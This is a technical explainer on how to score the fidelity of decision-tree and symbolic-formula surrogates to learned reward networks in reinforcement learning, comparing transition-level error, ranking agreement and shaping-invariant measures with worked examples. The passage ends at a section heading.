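# Measuring how faithfully a tree or formula reproduces a learned reward function

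## What does it mean for a tree or formula to be faithful to a reward network?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number to every step the agent can take. This function is easy to write down for a board game, but not for flying an aircraft in a way that an experienced pilot would approve of, so researchers often train a neural network to output the rewards instead, using people's judgements of the agent's behaviour as training data. Such a reward network can work well, but it has thousands of parameters or more, and nobody can tell what it rewards by looking at them.

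A surrogate is a readable stand-in for the reward network, such as a small decision tree or a short formula. Its fidelity is how closely it matches the network, whether or not the network is right. Anyone who inspects the surrogate to learn about the network depends on that match. The several measures of fidelity can disagree because an agent responds to rewards summed over time, not to any single reward.

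### States, actions and returns

At each moment the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the three together make up a transition. A trajectory is a run of transitions, one after another. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, write the reward for a transition as R(s, a, s′) and define the return of a trajectory as the discounted sum of its rewards:

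G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ·R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 8 counts as 8 if it comes immediately, 4 if it comes one step later, and 2 if it comes two steps later.

A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over any randomness in the starting state, the policy and the environment's response. An agent following an optimal policy may take a low reward now to get higher rewards later.

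### How a reward network learns from comparisons

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, give the usual reason for asking people to compare trajectories instead of scoring them. Relative judgements are easier to make and vary less, since the judge does not have to keep a scale in mind. A person therefore watches two trajectories and says which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects that preference to rewards. It gives the probability that the person prefers trajectory 2 to trajectory 1 as

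P(2 ≻ 1) = 1 / (1 + exp((G₁ − G₂) / β))

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns and β, a positive number, sets how noisy the choice is. If β = 1, equal returns give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 for trajectory 2 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Bewley and colleagues add up the rewards without discounting at this point. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) puts discounted sums into its account of the same model, which remains a standard starting point.

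Training uses the formula to infer rewards from preferences. The network outputs a reward for every transition in both trajectories. The rewards in each trajectory are summed to give its return, and the formula turns the two returns into a probability P for the preference the person expressed. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to minimise the sum of −log P over all the labelled pairs.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' returns, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it when the trajectories have equal length. The labels therefore don't fully determine the network's output, and training sets the rest in a way unrelated to anyone's preferences. A surrogate that reproduces the network's output exactly also reproduces that part.

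In many experiments, a program rather than a person compares the trajectories. It uses a known reward function, called the oracle reward, and the learning method receives only the resulting labels. Researchers can then check the learned reward against the oracle reward, which they cannot do when the preferences come from people.

### What a reward tree and a reward formula look like

Reward trees go back to *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021). Each internal node compares one feature of the state or action with a threshold, for instance whether the distance to the goal is at least 5.84. The result determines which branch to follow, and each leaf at the end of a path holds a single reward. The tree thus divides the space of states and actions into boxes and assigns the same reward to everything inside a box.

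*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) gives a very small example using CartPole, a task in which a cart slides along a track with a pole balanced on top. The oracle reward is 1 as long as the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. Kalra and Brown used preferences generated by this oracle to train a tree with three internal nodes and four leaves. Its nodes are softer than Bewley and Lecue's because each one combines cart position and pole angle into a probability of going left, which lets gradient descent train the whole tree at once. Following the more likely branch at each node turns it back into an ordinary tree. Heat maps of the nodes show that nearly all the routing depends on the pole's angle. A small angle leads to a reward near 1, and no node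 separates cart positions within the 2.4-unit limit from those outside it.

A symbolic reward formula computes the reward with arithmetic and logical operations. In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) found such formulas by evolution. Their method, LISR, keeps a population of formulas, swaps and mutates their parts, trains an agent on each, and favours the formulas whose agents score best over a whole episode. For PixelCopter, a game in which a helicopter flies past obstacles, it produced a formula of 22 operations on eight inputs. The neural module that generates rewards in a rival method has 5,634 parameters. The formula includes the tangent of the cosine of the distance to the next obstacle. Judging by the operators' names, its last line returns the smaller of a tenth of the agent's action and the result of an equality test.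 Sheikh and colleagues claim only that the formula is easier to analyse than a network, not that it is interpretable. They call it a symbolic tree because a diagram of its operations branches, but it is not a decision tree because it has no leaves with fixed rewards.

### Distilling a network and learning a tree directly

Distillation starts from a finished network. Someone runs the network on a collection of transitions, records the rewards and fits a tree or formula to them. This process does not use the original human preferences. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that existing methods for building optimal trees from labelled data would work here if the network's outputs replaced the labels. For formulas, the usual tool is symbolic regression, which searches through mathematical expressions for one that fits. *SymTorch*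 (2026) packages symbolic regression for components of neural networks and lets the user choose among formulas, from short ones that fit loosely to long ones that fit closely.

Neither of the two published examples was produced this way. Kalra and Brown fitted their tree to the preference labels, as Bewley and Lecue had done, and LISR used game scores. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write and revise reward code to account for expert demonstrations. *DT-PBO* (2025) grows a tree directly from pairwise comparisons and calls it a surrogate, meaning a stand-in for a person's unknown preferences rather than for a network. A tree learned directly has no reward network to be faithful to, so it can be compared only with the labels and, in an experiment with an oracle, the oracle reward.

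### Fidelity, accuracy and readability

Accuracy is how well a reward function matches what people want. If the network is inaccurate, a faithful surrogate reproduces its errors. CartPole shows how easily a learned reward can be inaccurate. In Kalra and Brown's training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart could leave the track, so the preferences carried hardly any information about the cart's position. Agents that started near the centre still did well, averaging 200 out of a possible 200 points when trained on the tree's hard output and 156.3 when trained on a reward network fitted to the same preferences. Agents that started at the edge of the permitted stretch averaged 7.7 with the tree and 20.7 with the network, compared with 172.0 for agents trained on the oracle reward.

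The low score at the edge suggests that the network had much the same fault as the tree, though nobody can confirm this by reading the network. A tree distilled from it with high fidelity would have reproduced the fault, which is what an auditor needs it to do. A surrogate closer to the truth than the network would have hidden the fault.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) examines how far fidelity and accuracy can differ, using ordinary regression data instead of rewards. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the actual costs, below both the network's 0.87 and the 0.78 of a linear model trained directly on the costs. Some gap between the two linear models was bound to appear, because least squares on the actual costs finds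 the linear model that fits them best, and a linear model fitted to anything else can at most match it on the same data. The informative result is therefore the size of the gap. In a further test on Californian house prices, fidelity was about 0.65 both in the middle range of incomes, where the network had trained, and in the top tenth, where it had not. Yet the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle range and better in the top tenth.

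Fidelity and performance are also only loosely related for surrogates of policies, where fidelity is usually the share of cases in which the surrogate picks the same action as the original. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a logistic regression that agreed with its policy 82.9% of the time but played the Atari game MsPacman badly, and a decision tree that agreed only 54.7% of the time but slightly outscored its policy in RoadRunner. One remedy is to measure fidelity and performance separately. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) fits a formula to the outputs of a small network that combines the answers of several language models, and scores the formula separately against the true outcomes, so that no claim about performance depends on agreement with the network.

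Readability is a separate property that depends on the reader as well as the surrogate. Size is a common but poor proxy for it. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees with about 1,800 leaves each as an interpretable audit trail, based on a count of the features they split on most often. The PixelCopter formula is tiny by comparison but hard to understand. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) points out that people may find a larger tree more readable than a smaller one if its attributes are easier to understand. Testing readability with readers is more direct. In *ReShap* (2026), participants answered four questions about a decision tree, each with its own feature values, while the experimenters recorded their answers, the time they took and how much they trusted the tree.

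A more readable tree can also perform worse. On Atari games, Kalra and Brown got their best results by averaging the reward over all the leaves of the tree, which means the reward can't be traced to one short chain of decisions.

### Three families of score and the evidence for them

The share of exact matches works well enough for policies but is of little use for rewards, because rewards are real numbers and a surrogate would rarely match the network exactly. A tree with four leaves, for example, can output only four values. Three kinds of score are used instead. Transition-level error is the gap between the surrogate's reward and the network's on a single transition, averaged over many transitions. Ranking agreement measures how often the surrogate and the network agree on which of two trajectories has the higher return, using the share of pairs or a related statistic. Shaping-invariant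 distances, such as the EPIC distance of Gleave and colleagues, compare two reward functions after removing differences that never change which policies are optimal, such as potential-based shaping.

There is almost no direct evidence on how distilled reward surrogates perform on any of these scores. In 2023, Kalra and Brown listed distilling existing reward networks into trees as future work. Eight searches of the preprint server arXiv, mostly restricted to 2025 and 2026, found no study that scores a tree or formula against a reward network. Such a study may exist, since the searches did not cover the wider web. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists only a few methods for readable reward functions. The closest, by Jenner and Gleave in 2022, transforms a given reward function into a more readable one under an invariance requirement, rather than approximating it with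 a small tree.

Most of the available numbers come from a related problem, in which researchers learn a reward function and score it against an oracle, as Bewley and colleagues did for reward trees in simulated flight. The same scores can be used here because they accept any two reward functions. The empirical findings may not hold, however, because an oracle reward is typically a short handwritten expression, whereas a reward network can have irregularities anywhere, including in states that its training data never reached.

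### The three-state example

An example small enough to check by hand shows how the scores differ. The environment has three states, A, B and C, and γ = 0.5. The agent can move from any state to any state, including the one it is already in, so there are nine transitions. The table gives the rewards of the network and two surrogates for each transition.

| Move | Network | Goal formula | Four-leaf tree |
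|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A to B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A to C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B to A | −6 | 0 | −5.5 |
| B to B | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| B to C | −5 | 1 | −5.5 |
| C to A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C to B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C to C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The goal formula is as short as a reward function can be: 1 for arriving at C, 0 for anything else.

The four-leaf tree comes from greedy variance splitting, the standard way to grow a regression tree. Each step adds the yes-or-no question that most reduces the spread of the network's rewards within the resulting groups, and each leaf predicts its group's average. The best first question is whether the move starts from B, since that separates −6, −3 and −5 from six rewards between 0 and 3. On both sides, the best next question is whether the move ends at B. The four moves that neither start nor end at B have rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, so their leaf predicts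 0.5. The leaf for moves into B from A and C predicts 3, the leaf for moves from B to A and C predicts −5.5, and the leaf for staying at B predicts −3.

The tree's reward is always within 0.5 of the network's. The goal formula is off by 6 on two of the nine moves and doesn't show that the network treats B differently from A. However, for each starting state, the network's reward for arriving at C is exactly 1 higher than its reward for arriving at A. The goal formula preserves this difference, while the tree gives both arrivals the same reward. Neither observation is enough to decide which surrogate is more faithful.

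## How closely does the surrogate match the network's reward on single transitions?

The most direct way to compare the four-leaf tree with the goal formula is one transition at a time. Running the network and the surrogate on the same n transitions gives two rewards for each transition i, yᵢ from the network and ŷᵢ from the surrogate.

### The scores and the changes they ignore

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared gaps between the two lists:

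MSE = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

The mean squared error (MSE) is zero only if the surrogate matches the network on every transition in the sample. Because of the squaring, one gap of 6 counts as much as 36 gaps of 1. The MSE also depends on the units of reward. An MSE of 0.2 is large if the network's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and tiny if they lie between −100 and 100.

Normalised mean squared error (NMSE) removes the units by comparing the errors with the spread of the network's own rewards. *Helix* (2026), a system for scientific problem solving that includes a search for formulas, defines it as

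NMSE = Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of the yᵢ. The more familiar R² is 1 − NMSE. It equals 1 for an exact match and 0 for a surrogate that gives the network's average reward to every transition. A surrogate that does worse than this constant has a negative R², with no lower limit. Not everyone normalises in the same way. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took the square root of the mean squared error and divided it by the largest absolute value, which usually makes the same errors look smaller. A normalised error is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states what it divided by.

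Pearson correlation measures how closely the points (ŷᵢ, yᵢ) follow a straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring the difference between reward functions, gives the formula √((1 − ρ)/2) for turning a correlation ρ into a distance between 0 and 1. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on how each function orders the transitions.

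Suppose a surrogate matches the network exactly, and someone then doubles all its rewards and adds 10. Its MSE and R² get worse, but its Pearson correlation stays at 1, because adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive one doesn't change it. Spearman correlation also stays the same under any other change that keeps the transitions in the same order.

Ignoring a positive scale factor in the rewards is harmless because doubling every reward doubles every return, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. Ignoring an offset is harmless if all trajectories have the same length. But if the agent can end an episode early, adding 10 to the reward at each step gives it a reason to keep going, and the Pearson correlation stays the same. A surrogate can have a perfect Spearman correlation with the network and still rank trajectories differently, even if they have equal lengths.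 Suppose the network's possible rewards are 0, 2 and 3, and the surrogate replaces them with 0, 2 and 10. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1. Without discounting, the network gives a higher return to two steps worth 2 each (4) than to a step worth 3 and a step worth 0 (3). The surrogate gives the second trajectory the higher return, 10 to 4.

### Why squared error is the default

The usual methods for fitting trees and formulas already minimise squared error. Each leaf of a regression tree predicts its group's average, which is the number with the smallest squared error, and the remaining error is the variance within the group. Greedy variance splitting, which produced the four-leaf tree, therefore chooses the split that most reduces the MSE at each step.

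Symbolic regression usually works towards a similar target. *Helix* scores candidate formulas by −log₁₀(NMSE), so each tenfold cut in the error adds 1 to the score. *SymMaP* (2025), which searches for formulas that set the parameters of linear equation solvers, uses 1/(1 + NRMSE), where NRMSE is a normalised root-mean-square error. Both use the training loss as the score, which avoids having to choose or justify a separate measure, but a good score then shows only that the fitting procedure worked.

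Some results from neighbouring problems suggest that a different target can do better. Bewley and colleagues grew some reward trees from preference labels by variance splitting, which they call "only loosely aligned" with fidelity to the preferences, and others by choosing the split that most reduced the number of wrongly predicted preferences. They then trained agents on the trees and measured how much return the agents lost under the oracle reward, on a scale where 0 matches an agent trained on the oracle and 1 matches a random policy. The median loss fell from 0.284 with variance splitting to 0.120 with the other criterion when flying in formation with another jet, from 0.126 to 0.040 when chasing a turning jet, and from 0.062 to 0.050 when landing. The splitting criterion can therefore matter a good deal for behaviour, but a distilled tree might not improve in the same way, because these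 trees had no reward network to reproduce.

For formulas, *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) describes a related problem in which a search guided by fitting error alone tends to settle on an expression with the wrong structure, because nearly every type of expression includes some members with low error. People read a surrogate for its structure, so a formula could match the network's rewards closely on the sampled transitions and still mislead them about which quantities the network combines and how.

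Another option is to match the network's gradients instead of its outputs. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) searches for a formula whose gradient points in the same direction as the network's at each input. It scales both gradients to length 1 and measures the squared error between them. This lets a formula match a network whose output is a distorted version of a simple quantity. For rewards, the method would have the same weakness as Spearman correlation, because squashing or stretching a reward can change which trajectory has the higher return without changing the gradient directions. The method also needs a differentiable surrogate, which rules out an ordinary tree with constant leaves.

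### Held-out transitions and the size of the surrogate

A network gives the same reward every time it sees the same transition, so a tree with enough leaves can match all its training transitions exactly. Its error on those transitions is then a poor guide to its error on others. Measuring the error on transitions held out from fitting avoids this problem. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) does this for a network that classifies polynomials by their roots, scoring the distilled tree's fidelity and accuracy separately on unseen data.

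Held-out data is easy to get in distillation because the network supplies the labels. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* fitted its trees to 100,000 state-action pairs and tested them on another 20,000. A large test set can still be too easy if it closely resembles the training set. Consecutive transitions are often nearly identical, so holding out whole trajectories is safer than holding out random transitions, though even that may not be enough. When Dahlin and colleagues distilled a policy for a racing game, trees of depth 16 or more agreed almost perfectly with it on the validation frames for each single track. The data for a track came from ten episodes that all began at the same point, so the validation frames probably looked much like the training frames.

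Another limitation of test sets, raised by Skalse and colleagues, is that a test score covers only the distribution the test data came from, and an agent that optimises the reward will move away from that distribution.

Allowing more leaves or a longer formula lowers the training error but makes the surrogate harder to read. A common compromise is to penalise size. Bewley and colleagues prune their trees by minimising the preference loss plus a penalty of α per leaf. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), which distils the policies of simulated creatures into formulas, scores each formula by its accuracy, with a penalty for the number of tokens. One of the formulas agreed with its network on about 99% of 512 random inputs.

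Other studies compare surrogates of several sizes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) tested trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 decision nodes on 14 held-out days. As the trees grew, their daily reward approached the original policy's, and it did so with fewer nodes when the method could grow some branches deeper than others. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, increasing the depth from 15 to 20 more than doubled the size of the trees, to about 4,200 leaves each.

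A larger surrogate can be less faithful than a smaller one. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled the same policy into a single tree with 100 leaves and into a random forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total. The single tree chose the same action as the policy in 78.3% of test states, and the forest did so in 63.3%. A forest averages many trees, so the two surrogates differ in more than size, but the result shows that a less readable surrogate may be no more faithful.

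### Scoring the three-state example

The three-state example needs no held-out data, because its nine transitions are all there are. The scores below give each of them equal weight.

| Score | Changes to the surrogate that it ignores | Four-leaf tree | Goal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | none | 1/6 | 11 |
| R² | none | 0.98 | −0.15 |
| Pearson correlation | offset, positive scale | 0.99 | −0.08 |
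| Spearman correlation | anything that keeps the order | 0.96 | 0 |

The tree is off by 0.5 on six transitions and exact on the other three. Its squared errors add up to 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so its mean squared error over the nine transitions is 1/6. The network's rewards have a mean of −2/3, and their squared deviations from that mean add up to 86, so R² is 1 − 1.5/86, or about 0.98.

The goal formula is off by 3 on three transitions and by 6 on two. Its squared errors add up to 99, which makes the MSE 11 and R² about −0.15. By this measure, a surrogate that gave every transition a reward of −2/3 would be more faithful. The formula still fits poorly after rescaling, since the best-fitting line has a slightly negative slope and accounts for less than 1% of the variance in the network's rewards.

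The tree does far better on all four scores, but it misses the extra 1 that the network gives for arriving at C instead of A. Growing the tree one leaf at a time shows why this omission barely affects its scores. R² is 0 with one leaf, 0.84 with two, 0.93 with three and 0.98 with four. Only the fifth and sixth leaves separate A from C, first for moves that start at A or C and then for moves that start at B. With six leaves the tree reproduces the network exactly, but the last two leaves together remove only 1.5 of the original 86, less than 2% of the variance. If each leaf added a penalty of 0.2 to the MSE, the best tree would have four leaves and would not separate A from C.

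Whether that difference matters depends on how rewards add up along a trajectory, which the discussion of potential-based shaping covers. No score in the table can show whether it matters, because each one treats the nine transitions as unrelated.

### When a small error hides a reversed preference

Minimising squared error makes a surrogate fit whatever varies most in the network's output, which may not be what decides the agent's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues give an extreme example. If R is any reward function that does not rate all policies equally, and ε is a small positive number, then εR and −εR rank policies in exactly opposite orders. They differ by 2εR on each transition, so their mean squared error is 4ε² times the average of R², which shrinks towards zero as ε does. Conversely, R and 1,000R rank all policies identically, but the mean squared error between them can be very large.

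When R is the network from the three-state example and ε = 0.01, the mean squared error between the two functions is 0.004. That is about a fortieth of the four-leaf tree's error, even though this surrogate reverses every preference.

Pearson correlation (−1) and R² (about −3.2) both detect this case. But normalising helps only because the reversed part is the whole reward. Suppose instead that a reward network scores flights of a fixed length, and each reward is the sum of two independent terms. One depends on the wind and has a standard deviation of 10, and the other depends on how smoothly the aircraft is flying and has a standard deviation of 1. The pilot can't affect the wind, so the wind term adds the same expected amount to every policy's return, and only the smoothness term distinguishes good flying from bad.

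A formula that reproduces the wind term but omits smoothness has an R² of 1 − 1/101, or 0.99, even though it rates all policies equally. A formula that includes smoothness with the wrong sign has an R² of 1 − 4/101, or 0.96, and a Pearson correlation of 0.98, but an agent trained on it would learn to fly as roughly as possible.

A limit on the largest gap guarantees something about behaviour, which a limit on the average gap does not. If the surrogate is never off by more than δ on any transition, its return for a trajectory is off by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). Comparing two policies involves two such errors, so an agent that picks the best policy under the surrogate loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) of the best return possible under the network.

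The guarantee is often too loose to be useful. For the four-leaf tree, δ and γ are both 0.5, so the loss is at most 2. But an agent that starts at A always earns between 0 and 2 under the network's reward, with the maximum coming from moving to C and staying there, so every policy meets the bound. A small mean squared error gives an even weaker guarantee. Over 10,000 equally weighted transitions, an MSE of 0.01 allows a gap of 10 on one of them, and an agent looking for high rewards may seek out that transition.

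### Evidence from surrogates of policies

How often this goes wrong with real reward networks is unknown. Six further searches, again not exhaustive, turned up no paper from 2025 or 2026 that reports the R² or squared error of a surrogate for such a network. Two studies come close, but neither approximates a learned reward network. *SINDy-RL* (2024) fits polynomials to rewards from the environment, and for a simulated swimmer the result was roughly the swimmer's velocity in one direction. *Reinforcement Learning with a Bilevel World-Model Architecture for Scan-Order Optimisation* (2026) checks a surrogate reward for laser manufacturing on both ranking and magnitude, but the original is a physical simulation and the surrogate is an ensemble of trees too large to read in practice.

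The closest evidence on behaviour comes from studies of surrogates for policies. These studies measure agreement on actions, so their figures do not apply to reward error. However, they do test whether agreement on single steps leads to similar results over a whole episode.

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, a faithful logistic regression played MsPacman badly, and a less faithful tree beat the original policy in RoadRunner. Both mismatches involved surrogates fitted to very little data. The method uses one borderline state for each pair of actions, which gives 36 states in MsPacman and 153 in RoadRunner.

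*ReShap*, which shares two authors with that study, instead fits its surrogates to every state that the policy visits in 1,000 episodes. For the same games and training algorithms, the logistic regression earned 74.1% of the original policy's return in MsPacman, and the tree earned 98.9% in RoadRunner. The tree no longer beat the original policy, so the earlier result may have been partly due to the small sample.

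The mismatch between agreement and return persisted, though. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft softly, a tree agreed with one policy in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression agreed in only 73.0% and earned 198.4%. *ReShap* concludes that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who wants to replace the policy with the surrogate. But for an auditor, a surrogate that earns twice the return has also failed, because it behaves differently from the policy it is meant to explain.

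Small errors can also build up over an episode. *ReShap* tried a linear regression that predicted the action's number and rounded it to the nearest valid one. In LunarLander, its errors accumulated until the craft crashed, and even for the best of the three policies its return was −258.1% of the original.

In an older experiment, Dahlin and colleagues compared agreement with a numerical error on MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They distilled a policy into trees of depth 2 to 9 and measured agreement on a grid of states. They also ran the policy and each tree from 400 starting points and computed the normalised root-mean-square error between the returns. For ordinary trees, agreement rose steadily with depth, and trees of depth 7 or more matched or slightly exceeded the original policy's performance. The error hardly changed and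 even rose a little, so the researchers judged agreement the better predictor of performance in this task. For soft trees, whose nodes weigh several features at once, agreement peaked at depth 5 and then fell, apparently because the deeper trees overfitted.

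## Does the surrogate rank trajectories as the network does?

An agent trained on a reward function seeks high returns, which are the sums of rewards along trajectories, so errors on single transitions affect it only by changing those sums. Ranking scores therefore compare the network's returns with the surrogate's across the same set of trajectories.

### Four scores for a ranking

0-1 agreement is the share of trajectory pairs that the network and the surrogate put in the same order, and 0-1 loss is the share they order differently. Ordering the pairs at random would give an agreement of about 0.5. Both scores count reversing two trajectories with nearly equal returns as heavily as reversing the best and worst in the set.

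Log-likelihood takes the size of the gap into account. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the surrogate's two returns into a probability q for the order that the network gives them, and the score is the average of −log q, so lower is better. Reward networks train on the same quantity, with people's labels in place of the network's order. As a measure of fidelity it has a flaw, because exaggerated gaps improve it. Suppose β = 1 and the network's returns for two trajectories differ by 1. A surrogate with the same gap scores 0.31, while one with a gap of 3 scores 0.05. The flaw disappears if the network's own probability p serves as the target:

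−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q = p. The surrogate with the right gap now scores 0.58, and the one with the exaggerated gap scores 0.86.

Kendall's τ summarises the agreement between two rankings of a whole set. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. Without ties, τ is twice the 0-1 agreement minus 1, so 90% agreement means a τ of 0.8. A variant called τ-b corrects for ties:

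τ-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Here P counts the pairs that the surrogate and the network rank in the same order, Q the pairs they rank in opposite orders, X the pairs that only the surrogate ties, and Y the pairs that only the network ties. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* to compare a reward function with a person's preferences, and call the result the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. They note that it can also compare two reward functions, which is the comparison needed to measure fidelity.

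Gleave and colleagues defined episode return correlation (ERC) as a baseline for EPIC. It is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of returns, converted into a distance between 0 and 1 by the same formula as for single transitions. It depends on the sizes of the returns as well as their order.

### Ties, discounting and length

The three-state example shows how much the treatment of ties can matter. Treating each of its nine transitions as a one-step trajectory gives 36 pairs. The network ties three pairs and orders the other 33. The goal formula orders 18 pairs and agrees with the network on nine of those. The four-leaf tree agrees with the network on 28 of the 33 pairs and ties the other five.

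| Score | Four-leaf tree | Goal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 agreement, surrogate's ties count as wrong | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| 0-1 agreement, surrogate's ties count as half right | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0-1 agreement, surrogate's ties left out | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| τ-b | 0.92 | 0 |

Leaving out ties gives the tree a perfect score even though it never distinguishes arriving at A from arriving at C. Bewley and colleagues count a tie as an error, which avoids this. But their oracle breaks ties at random, so even the oracle's reward would be counted wrong on those pairs.

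Ties are a particular problem for trees. Without discounting, a tree's return depends only on how many steps a trajectory spends in each leaf, so two trajectories with the same counts tie even if they differ in other ways. A network rarely produces exact ties, but it produces many near-ties, and their order may reflect chance variation in training. Reporting agreement separately for small and large gaps in the network's returns shows whether the surrogate disagrees with the network only on near-ties.

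Returns should be computed with the discount factor the agent uses. With γ = 0.5, the network's return for going from A to B and back is 3 − 6/2 = 0, the same as for staying at A. Without discounting it is −3, so staying at A is better. Many methods train the network on undiscounted sums, but a score computed from such sums can measure agreement with a ranking that a discounting agent never uses. Muslimani and colleagues define their coefficient for a reward function together with a discount factor, which avoids the ambiguity.

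Comparing trajectories of different lengths is a useful test when the agent can end an episode early, because it exposes a constant offset in the surrogate's rewards. In Bewley and colleagues' landing task, an episode ends when the aircraft passes a reference point on the runway, and they kept all learned rewards negative so that a longer flight could not raise the return. Ranking long trajectories is also a less strict test than ranking one-step segments, because the surrogate's errors at different steps can cancel.

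### Paths that share their endpoints

The tree looks far better than the goal formula on single transitions, but worse on two-step paths that start and end at A. The table shows the returns of these paths with γ = 0.5.

| Path | Network | Goal formula | Four-leaf tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-A-A | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A-B-A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A-C-A | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The goal formula matches all three returns exactly, although it gives the wrong reward for both moves in A-B-A. Its reward is 3 too low for the move from A to B and 6 too high for the move back. Discounting halves the second error, so the two errors cancel in the return.

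The tree's errors on single transitions are small, but it ties A-C-A with A-A-A, while the network ranks A-C-A higher. It also ranks A-B-A below A-A-A, although the network ties them. The tree's τ-b is 0.5 and the formula's is 1, and the correlations between the returns happen to have the same values. For every other choice of first and last state, the formula also orders the three possible middle states as the network does, and the tree again ties the routes through A and C. An agent trained on the tree would therefore have no reason to go to C instead of A.

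### How the first and last states distort the score

Potential-based shaping explains why the two comparisons disagree. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition, where the potential Φ assigns a number to every state. Along a trajectory, each intermediate state's potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. Discounting makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel. Over T steps, only the ends remain:

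shaped return = original return + γᵀ·Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The network's rewards are the goal formula's rewards plus shaping with a potential of 6 at B and 0 at A and C. A two-step path therefore loses 6 if it starts at B and gains 6/4 = 1.5 if it ends there. Shaping doesn't change the return of a path from A to A. The next table shows how the correlation with the network's returns changes as the comparison includes more paths.

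| Two-step paths | Goal formula | Four-leaf tree |
|---|---|---|
| From A to A (3 paths) | 1 | 0.50 |
| From A to any state (9 paths) | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| From any state to any state (27 paths) | 0.13 | 0.99 |

Across all 27 paths, the tree looks almost perfect because it reproduces the loss of 6 for starting at B. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so this loss doesn't affect what it should do. The gain for ending at B appears only because the path is cut short, and the next step would cancel it. This gain also shrinks as paths get longer, and would be about 0.006 after ten steps.

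Gleave and colleagues proved that when start states vary, shaping can move the ERC distance between two reward functions anywhere between 0 and 1 without changing their optimal policies. Suppose trajectories start at either X or Y, and any two reward functions are both shaped with a potential of c at X and −c at Y. Every return from X falls by c and every return from Y rises by c. As c grows, this shift outweighs all other differences and the correlation approaches 1. If one of the functions gets the opposite potentials, the correlation approaches −1. (The potentials printed in the proof are equal at X and Y in the first case. With only two start states, that would shift all returns by the same amount and leave the correlation unchanged, so the argument needs unequal ones.) The problem also arises in practice. In a simple task with random starts, the ERC distance between two equivalent rewards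 was 0.56.

Shaping does not change ERC if all trajectories have the same first and last states and, when the agent discounts, the same length. For endless trajectories with discounting, a common first state is enough. The condition for pairwise scores is weaker, because different pairs can start in different places. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, for endless trajectories, their coefficient is unaffected by all shaping if and only if the two members of each pair have the same distribution of start states. In a simulator, it is easy to match the members of a pair by resetting to the same state and running two policies from it. ERC pools all the returns, so the nearest equivalent is to compute it separately for each start state.

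### What a matching ranking leaves open

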